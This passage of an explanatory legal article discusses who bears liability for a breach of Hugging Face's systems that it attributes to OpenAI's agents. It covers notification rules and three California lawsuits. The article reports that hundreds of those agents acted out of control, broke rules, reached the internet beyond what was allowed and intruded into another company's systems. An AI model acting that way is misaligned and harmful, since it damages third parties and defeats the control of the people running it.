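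Australia's main data-breach law places the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. A new rule could require the company running the agent to report it. Even if OpenAI had learned of the break-in only at the end of June and had been given the 15 days that California allows for critical safety incidents, it would have had to notify Australia by mid-July. Such a rule would be fairly easy to comply with, since companies would only have to report events that had already happened. But it would apply only to future incidents and would not decide who bears the cost of this one.

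### Three lawsuits in California

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's hacking law and a law that bars companies from blaming an autonomous AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

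LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The best evidence is the warnings OpenAI's staff received in May and June, but those concerned OpenAI's own systems and the agents' access to the internet. OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone there knew about the intrusion at Hugging Face while it was under way. The court may therefore have to decide whether a company acts "knowingly" when it knows its agents are breaking rules but not whom they will attack.

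The court may never get that far, because LASST must first show that it can bring the case. The hacking law gives the right to sue to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data who suffered a loss. LASST also wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*), but such an order would not compensate Hugging Face.

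Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed the second suit on November 12, also in San Francisco, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit uses California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. It is the most ambitious of the three suits but the least likely to settle who pays for a break-in, because it is mainly about future danger and because the state's unfair competition law generally allows court orders and the return of money, but not damages.

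California then sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). That may be fair, given the incidents at other labs, but it does not address whether OpenAI is responsible for this one. A state can usually enforce its business laws without having suffered a loss itself, so California should avoid LASST's difficulty. Its case is therefore the most likely of the three to produce a ruling on whether a developer is liable for a break-in that none of its employees ordered.

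Hugging Face has the clearest claim to compensation. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A negligence claim does not require malice, so his statement would not prevent one, but it suggests that Hugging Face may prefer a private settlement, which would compensate the company without setting a precedent.

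OpenAI both built the models and ran the agents in the Hugging Face breach, so a ruling on it would probably not determine how to divide the cost when a lab builds the model and another company runs the agent. Most companies that use agents get the model from somebody else. Until a court takes up such a case, the division will depend mainly on their contracts, which the lab usually writes.
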